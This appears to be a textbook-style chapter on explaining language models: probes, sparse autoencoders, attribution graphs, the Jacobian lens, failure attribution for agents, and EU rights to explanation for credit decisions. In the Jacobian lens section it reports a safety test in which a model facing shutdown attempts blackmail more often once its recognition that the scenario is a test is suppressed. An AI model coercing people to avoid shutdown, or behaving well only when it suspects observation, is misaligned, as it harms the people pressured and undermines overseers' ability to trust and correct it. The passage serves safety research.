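Researchers with access to a model's network can examine its calculations directly, while someone who has only its answers can compare its stated reasons with its behaviour. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and in a language model it produces one list for every token. A single activation, like a single number in Stripe's embeddings, rarely corresponds to anything with a name, so researchers first have to find units in the activations that people can understand.

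### A direction for "striped"

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed explaining image classifiers through concepts that people choose. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's label "zebra". She collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a small linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped group, is the concept vector v. Its effect on the label for a photograph x is

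S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the photograph's activations at that layer, and h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of them. In a layer with only two numbers, v might be (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient (2, −0.5). S is then 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Kim and colleagues compute S for many zebra photographs and report the share for which it is positive. They also repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, because even a meaningless direction has some effect.

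The result describes how the network treats zebras in general, in terms of stripes instead of pixels. It relies on the assumption that the network represents "striped" as a single direction and that a small step along that direction is informative.

The definition still works for a language model, because h can be the log-probability of a word or any other function that reduces the output to a single number. Choosing the concepts is harder than for an image classifier. A person can list most of what might distinguish a zebra from a horse, but not, in advance, everything that might influence a letter or a summary.

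### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. For example, a bank could train one to detect whether a loan application mentions religion, using the activations of the language model that judges the applications. If the probe works on new applications, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it in its decision.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example of information that is present but unused, although they read the activations with a different tool. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, they could read "Spanish" from the activations whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside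 the network, the model named French as the language and changed its author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that "Spanish" explained all three outputs.

### Splitting activations into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without naming them first. They developed the method because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

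The autoencoder is a small separate network. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features a, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and the feature values aᵢ are never negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises active features, so that only a few of perhaps millions are active on any token. Researchers then look at texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

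Feature labels can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature they thought represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Researchers have no comparable complete list of inputs for testing a feature labelled "harmful request".

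The rebuilt activations also lose information. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on autoencoder features, and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. An ordinary probe is enough for someone who already knows what to look for. Autoencoder features may still help someone who doesn't, but that benefit is harder to measure.

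### From features to a graph

Features show what is present in the activations, but an explanation also needs to show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic link features in an attribution graph, which traces the steps from a prompt to one output token.

A language model has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs do. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP at layer l is

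ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

where a(k) is the list of features that read from layer k, and W(k→l) is the set of weights with which they write to layer l. Training again minimises the error, ŷ(l) minus the true MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers take these steps:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the activations.
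2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term wherever it is wrong on this prompt. The result produces exactly the same output as the original model.
3. They compute the influence of each active feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activation times the weight between them.
4. They remove the weaker links and group similar features by hand.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.1 from an error term, for a total input of 1.6. The links add up to the total, as the Shapley contributions to the credit score did, but partly because the error terms make up any difference. So an exact match with the original output is not evidence that the graph has the right steps.

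Without the corrections, the match is much worse. On a small 18-layer model, the transcoder version's most probable token matched the original's only 50 percent of the time. This test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder's average normalised error in rebuilding the MLP outputs was about 11.5 percent for the small model and, even with 30 million features, 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

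### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

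A graph describes the version of the model with the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

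The swap is the strongest of these results because the model gave the specific new answer that the swap was expected to produce. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. But the changes made to features are often more extreme than those that occur naturally. Suppressing a feature here means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value rather than to zero, and some swaps to places outside the United States needed larger changes than the swap to California.

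### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how, its output described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 95.

The graph shows two main calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. The two results combine near the end to give 95. Almost no features represent the complete answer before the last layers, and the researchers' account has no step that carries a 1.

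The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the longer prompt had not changed the method. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its data but learned to do them through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. The stated method is a correct way to add the numbers, and the network does combine the 6 and the 9, but overall it is a poor description of how this model reached its answer.

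Suppressing features for the last digits disrupted the last-digit calculation but left the estimate of size mostly intact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. They point out that this keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the claim that the model does two calculations better than they support any exact account of what happens when part of one is missing.

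### What the graphs leave out

Both examples are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, they say, the published account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their estimate is rough and personal, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask, so it can't be used as the probability that a graph would explain a particular loan decision.

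Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. The graph traced this choice to features active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That recognition affects which tokens the model attends to, and the method takes those attention patterns as given.

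In other cases, too much of the calculation is in the error terms. When the researchers asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when a feature's inactivity matters. For example, the model has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires knowing why those features were off.

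The transcoder can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders imitate the model more accurately, but their features also seemed to be less general. Researchers partly solve this by grouping features by hand, but the explanation then depends on their judgment.

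To test the links more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that stronger links tend to matter more. Predictions for a whole chain were less reliable. One layer after a change, the directions in which the original model and the version with the transcoder responded had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, and the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about a single step than about a long sequence, even though the sequence is what makes the graph look like an explanation.

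### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, needs no transcoder. It asks which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer l, they compute

J(l) = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h(l)

where h(l) is the activations at layer l for one token, and h_final is the activations at the last layer for that token or a later one. They average over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one fixed matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model itself uses to score its next token, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The method replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear step. Averaging removes what is peculiar to any one prompt, so the lens shows what the model is generally ready to put into words.

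One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" was among the top words, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, which makes the evidence more systematic than the Dallas example. The swap made the expected new answer the most probable one in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer. This counts against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8".

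The words shown by the lens never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, and some information that the model uses doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no number for the line length. Forcing a different number into the activations made no difference. When the researchers asked the model for the length, the number appeared in the lens, and forcing in a different number changed the answer. A concept's absence from the lens therefore doesn't show that the model ignored it.

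The lens also shows single tokens, not how they relate to each other. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" together can't tell which step led to which. An attribution graph is designed to show this. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some readings and don't know whether these are noise.

The lens can still reveal an influence on a particular decision. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for these and related words and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the altered runs, it still refused on ethical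 grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

### The old axes

All these methods are post-hoc and need access to the network's internals. They differ in what someone has to train or compute first, and in whether the result is local or global.

| Method | What someone trains or computes first | Local or global | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | A linear classifier for one concept | Global, for one label | Share of inputs on which the concept raises the score |
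| Probe | A linear classifier for one concept | Local readings | Whether the concept is present |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of features | General features, local readings | Active features |
| Attribution graph | A cross-layer transcoder | Local graph of general features | Linked features |
| Jacobian lens | An average over 1,000 prompts | One general map, local readings | Ranked words |

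The division into local and global explanations is still clear enough, but several methods combine the two. An attribution graph is local because its activations, attention patterns and error terms come from one prompt. But researchers train its features on broad text, and a label such as "Texas" is supposed to hold wherever the feature is active.

The transcoder's weights link features independently of any prompt, so they could in principle give a global explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these links hard to understand. The network has millions of features, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, even though that weight never affects what the model does. The links became readable when the researchers considered only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions. They could then explain addition in general, but only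 because they had chosen a task whose cases can all be listed.

LIME and attribution graphs are both post-hoc explanations, but only attribution graphs describe the model's intermediate steps. LIME's surrogate only has to give nearly the same score as the credit scorer for similar applicants. An attribution graph can reproduce every output and still be unfaithful to the mechanism, so researchers have to change the intermediate steps to test it.

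Minimality conflicted with completeness in the credit scorer, and in these graphs it can also conflict with faithfulness. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept over several layers.

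Each graph also explains only one token. If a loan model answers only "approve" or "refuse", a single graph might show whether features for the applicant's religion contributed. If the model writes a letter, someone would again have to choose which words to explain. Even a correct graph wouldn't show the applicant what to change, although a developer could use it to choose changes to the application to test.

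Limited access is a bigger obstacle for these methods than for most earlier ones. Outsiders can delete a sentence from a prompt to a Claude model, but they can't suppress its "Texas" features. Anthropic's researchers produced the results above on the company's own models, so outsiders can only try the methods on open ones. The Jacobian lens makes this easier because it needs no separate training. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Such a reproduction supports the method but doesn't confirm what happens inside Claude.

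### Whether the mechanisms are shared

These results also bear on whether a foundation model works like one model or many. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses part of the addition mechanism in other tasks, which is the kind of evidence the Stanford researchers had in mind. The feature that combines endings of 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

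They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features identified as multilingual in these graphs, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs after the weaker links were removed, so the calculations only partly overlapped. Gurnee and colleagues made the same concept swap across different questions, for example replacing France with China in questions about France's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

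This is good evidence against the extreme view that every task has its own mechanism. It is weaker evidence about how much is shared, because a failed swap may mean that the model uses a different mechanism or that the researchers chose the wrong direction for the concept. The absence of a common feature for "during" is also ambiguous, since either the model or the transcoder may divide the concept. None of these experiments compares arithmetic with translation, which have little in common according to a guess in the Stanford report. An explanation of 36 + 59 can extend to a journal's publication date, but researchers know this only because they found the same feature there and changed it.

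## An airline-booking agent: explaining a sequence of actions

An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent changing a flight booking may write thousands of tokens and alter the airline's records. An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, usually a call to a tool such as a booking database, and receives the result before choosing the next one. In an invented example, a customer wants to move a booking for herself and her son from Friday to Saturday.

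| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks the agent to move both of them to Saturday |
| 2 | The agent looks up the booking, which lists two passengers |
| 3 | The agent searches Saturday's flights and finds one at noon |
| 4 | The agent writes a plan to rebook one passenger |
| 5 | The customer confirms the noon flight |
| 6 | The agent calls the rebooking tool for one passenger |

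The tool accepts the call, the agent reports success, and the son still has a seat on Friday's flight. The last action was reasonable given the plan, but the plan had been wrong since step 4.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanation methods built for classifiers are a poor fit for such a run. They describe a classifier as y = f(x), a fixed function from one input to one output. An agent instead produces a trajectory:

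τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t (such as its plan and notes), aₜ is its action, and oₜ is what it then observes. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, so someone investigating a failure wants to know where and why the run went wrong, rather than which feature mattered. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably" to diagnose such failures.

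### A job-posting classifier and two agents

For the classifier comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained two models to separate IT job postings from others and explained them with SHAP and LIME. They then altered the inputs slightly and measured how stable the feature rankings were. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on weighted word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network. This tests robustness, not faithfulness, since a stable ranking can still be wrong about the model. The lower figure also shows that attribution was less stable on the more complex classifier, even with no agent involved.

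The agent experiments used two existing benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the 50 customer-service tasks in TAU-bench Airline, which provides simulated booking tools, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 of the web research tasks in AssistantBench. As the judge, GPT-5 read the log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six kinds of violation it contained. In the invented run, a good judge would mark inconsistent state tracking, because the plan contradicts the booking record.

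The table shows the results for the airline tasks. The study reports only rates, so the counts are our own calculation.

| Violation | Failed runs (of 19) | Successful runs (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions don't fit the user's goal | 12 (63%) | 13 (42%) |
| Poor awareness of errors or recovery from them | 13 (68%) | 21 (68%) |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 10 (53%) | 6 (19%) |
| Incorrect tool call | 6 (32%) | 14 (45%) |
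| Wrong choice of tool | 5 (26%) | 9 (29%) |
| Departure from the plan | 4 (21%) | 4 (13%) |

Chaduvula and colleagues emphasise state tracking. State-tracking violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for runs without one.

### How much 50 runs can show

The study's numbers are inconsistent. All twelve rates match 19 failures and 31 successes, but the study's summary of the runs gives 22 failures and 28 successes. No whole number of runs out of 22 gives the reported 53 percent. If the only error is that three failed runs were counted as successes, the state-tracking violation would still be more common in failures even in the least favourable case, at 45 percent against 21 percent in successes.

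A bigger problem is that the difference may be due to chance. By our calculation with Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as unusual as 10 of 19 against 6 of 31 would occur about 3 percent of the time if the violation were unrelated to the outcome. But the researchers compared six violations, and a standard correction for that raises the figure to about 16 percent. The result is worth following up in a larger study, but it doesn't establish that state tracking is what separates failed runs from successful ones.

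AssistantBench supports even weaker conclusions, because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. (The study also reports an accuracy of 17.39 percent, although 2 of 33 is 6 percent. The higher figure may include partial credit.) The judge marked a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call this a decisive failure mode, but two runs picked at random from the 33 would both lack the mark 29 percent of the time. They also call departures from the plan "hard blockers" in these tasks, based on a single run.

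Even a reliable difference would not show that the violation caused the failures. A booking with four passengers and two connections gives an agent more chances both to lose track of something and to fail in other ways. Signs in the log that a run was going badly, such as a customer's complaints, may also have made the judge more likely to flag faults. Incorrect tool calls were more common in *successful* runs, possibly because agents that attempt more also make more small errors that they can fix. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mainly support conclusions about correlation.

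### SHAP on the six violations

To compare the two kinds of explanation directly, Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into six yes-or-no inputs, one per violation, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then applied SHAP to the regression. The average size of the contributions was 0.47 for fit with the user's goal, 0.42 for both state tracking and tool correctness, and 0.12 or lower for the other three.

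As with the credit scorer, each contribution is a weight times the input's distance from its average. For a yes-or-no input that is "yes" in a share p of runs, the contribution's average size is the weight times 2p(1 − p). If we average over all 50 runs, the weights are about 0.95 for fit with the goal and 0.97 for state tracking. Fit with the goal ranks first only because it varies more, since the judge marked it in 25 runs and state tracking in 16.

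The researchers conclude that SHAP can rank kinds of violation across many runs but can't locate the failure in a single run. They gave it six marks for each whole run, with no step numbers, so no method could have recovered the step from those inputs. They used SHAP to explain a classifier of finished runs and never applied attribution to a choice the agent made during a run, so the study doesn't show whether attribution would work there.

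### The explanation packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation should come as a package of three parts, which they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. For the invented run, it could look like this:

- **Account:** the agent moved one passenger because its plan left out the son.
- **Linked evidence:** the booking record from step 2, the plan from step 4 and the details of the call in step 6.
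- **Verification signals:** the judge's mark for inconsistent state tracking, and a replay in which someone corrects the plan and the agent then moves both passengers.

The format also works for a classifier. The packet for a job posting would contain the SHAP or LIME scores, the posting with its predicted label, and a measure of how stable the scores are.

The linked evidence is better than an agent's own description of its actions, because a reader can check each statement against the log. But the log can only show that the account fits the order of events. Of the items listed, only the replay tests whether the plan caused the mistake. The study reports the judge's marks but no replays, and it doesn't test whether the packets helped anyone find a fault.

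Different readers also need different parts of the packet. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, match log trails and reproducible justifications to auditors, and simple, nontechnical explanations to end users. The airline's developers would want all of it, while the mother mostly needs to know that her son is still on the Friday flight and how to move him to another flight.

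### Finding the step that went wrong

Chaduvula and colleagues claim that reading logs for violations "consistently localizes" breakdowns, but they had no independently marked steps to check this against. Other researchers have built benchmarks that include such steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each failure.

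Under their definition, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and correcting the later actions too, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Read literally, this means even a harmless early slip could be decisive, since the corrected later actions would make the run succeed anyway. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

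In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Their 170 failed runs include 39 from TAU-bench's retail tasks, which resemble the airline ones. Their program first writes checks based on the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the log. One check compares the number of T-shirt options the agent reported with the number the tool returned. A GPT-5 judge then reads the log and any violations of these checks. On the retail runs, including the violations raised the share of correctly identified steps from 29.9 to 42.7 percent.

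The violations can also mislead the judge. In one long run, they pointed to a safety filter that blocked the agent near the end, but the original error was the agent's false belief that it had downloaded a PDF. This illustrates the worry about the six marks in the airline study, that a real violation may be only a symptom. Annotators labeled a third of the retail failures as cases where the agent lacked information it needed. The judge never correctly gave that label in the two versions of the method for which Barke and colleagues break down the results by cause.

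In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a more complete log makes it easier to find the step that caused a failure. They recorded 220 failures, including everything each agent received, such as its instructions, and everything it wrote. A judge given the full record found the right step 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when given only the agents' outputs. They also assign blame differently from Zhang and colleagues. If a later agent has the job of catching an error and misses it, they blame that agent. If a checking agent had approved the plan before step 6, they would blame the checker, while Zhang and colleagues would still blame step 4.

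Newer models do better at the task than those of 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, using short logs that averaged nine steps and long ones that averaged 29. We calculate from their percentages that there were 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The table compares the best step accuracy for each log length with figures from the other studies, in percent.

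| Study and setting | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all logs | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Barke and colleagues, retail tasks, GPT-5 with violations | 66.7 | 42.7 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, full record and reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The rows use different runs and different rules for blame, so we can't use them to rank the methods. They do show that a judge reading a log still can't reliably find the faulty step, especially in long runs. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 was right about 11 of 28. Barke and colleagues' judge was right up to 82.5 percent of the time on cloud-service incidents, whose logs had a median length of three steps.

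Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small open models processing the logs. A probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model found the faulty step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model itself named it in at most 14 percent. The researchers conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. That may be too strong, because they trained the probes on logs with the faulty step marked, and the probes may have learned where mistakes usually occur.

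### Attribution within a run

All these judges read a log and give an opinion, which is closer to a self-explanation than to SHAP. But one can also apply the older kind of attribution to a run. At any step, the agent is a function from everything in its context so far to its next action, so one can treat the earlier steps as the inputs and the probability of that action as the number to explain.

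Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the log to the model one step at a time and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

With invented probabilities for the call that moved one passenger, the calculation looks like this:

| Log revealed up to | Probability of the call | Gain from this step |
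|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.01 | |
| Step 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Step 4 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Step 5 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The plan in step 4 has the largest gain. The method computes gains with a Shapley calculation that uses only the actual order of the steps instead of averaging over all orders. It then deletes sentences within the most important steps to find which ones mattered.

The method also works when nothing has visibly failed. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that gives a refund to a customer who only asked about a late parcel, because its memory recorded that refunds had earned high ratings. A search for errors in the agent's log would find nothing. Their evidence is thin, though, because they tested the method on eight runs they had constructed themselves.

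Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They marked the main cause of an action in 1,351 runs, with help from a language model and human review. Leave-one-out, which deletes one step at a time, ranked the marked cause first in 53.7 percent of runs, and revealing the log step by step did so in 36.9 percent. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 85 percent of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 37 percent when it came earlier.

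Revealing the log did better than leave-one-out for actions that simply carried out the user's task, which reversed the earlier order. When the cause was further back in the log, revealing the log was right in 47 percent of these runs and leave-one-out in 12 percent. Leave-one-out probably did worse because the agent's later steps repeat the user's request, so deleting the original changes little. It had the same weakness when two retrieved passages gave the same release date.

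Even a single action can have several explanations. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. It decides to cancel because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it takes the reservation number from the customer's request. They therefore require a question about a particular detail, such as where the number came from, and compare the action with an alternative that lacks that detail. In the invented run, the answer to "why the noon flight?" is in steps 3 and 5, and the answer to "why one passenger?" is in step 4.

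Liu and colleagues' method uses gradients from three small open models and a language model to settle disagreements. It found the right source for 64.5 percent of questions, compared with 60.4 percent for the best large model that only read the log. Since the method needs only the log, it works for agents built on closed models. But the small models did not choose the action, so the result shows which steps would support the action. Liu and colleagues do not claim to trace the acting model's own computation.

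These studies support the view that attribution can be applied to agents, but only if its units change from features to steps and someone specifies which action, and which aspect of it, to explain. The accuracy figures are modest, though the judges' figures are modest too.

Attribution still doesn't show where a run went wrong. If the booking had listed only one passenger, the plan in step 4 would have been correct and could have had the same gain. Calling the plan a mistake requires comparing it with the booking record, which is the kind of check *AgentRx* generates. The same limit applied to the credit scorer, where a contribution of −0.8 from the debt ratio didn't show whether the bank was right to refuse the loan.

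To confirm that the plan caused the failure, the airline could correct the plan and let the agent continue from there. It would have to do this several times, because the agent may act differently on each run. It would also have to use a copy of the booking system, because a rerun on the real one could change the customer's flight again. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested such reruns as a way to check suspected steps. The reruns raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, which by our calculation means the faulty step was correctly identified in six more of the 220 failures.

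## The legal right to an explanation when a language model takes part in a decision

A lender that refuses someone a loan may have a legal duty to explain, whereas an airline can decide for itself how thoroughly to investigate an agent's mistake. Suppose a bank gives a language model a borrower's whole file, including her application, a year of bank statements and a letter from her employer. The model writes a half-page summary that mentions her debts, a missed payment and irregular work, and it recommends refusal. A loan officer reads only the summary and refuses the loan. Her employer had written that her job would become permanent the next month, but the summary left this out.

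### Whether the decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

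The bank could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a loan officer made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) weakened that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts, a consumer couldn't get credit because of his SCHUFA score and asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the companies using them made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the Court held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract.

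By the same reasoning, the model's recommendation could count as the decision in the loan case, since the officer read nothing else. The answer is less clear if she also read the file and sometimes overruled the model. The bank could check how often its officers follow the recommendation, but even if the rate is high, they might have reached the same conclusions without it. A better test would be to give some officers the files without the recommendation and compare their decisions.

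In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated a probability and another used it. In the loan case, the bank runs the model itself and the output is a text. Neither difference seems to help the bank much, because a recommendation to refuse is closer to a decision than a probability is. A summary without a recommendation is a harder case, because it could determine the outcome by leaving out the permanent job, even though the officer weighed everything she read. The Court does not appear to have ruled on either kind of text.

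Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the borrower does not have to invoke it. If none of the three exceptions applies, no explanation would make the decision lawful.

### What the bank would have to explain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the articles refer only to information and the word "explanation" appears in the non-binding preamble. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. In the terms of the older taxonomy, the person can ask for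 parts of both the global and the local explanation.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. This explanation was intelligible but inconsistent with the refusal.

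An Austrian court had already held that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling considered the firm's answer sufficient. The woman went to a second court, in Vienna, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

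The CJEU instead required the firm to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an account is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require it.

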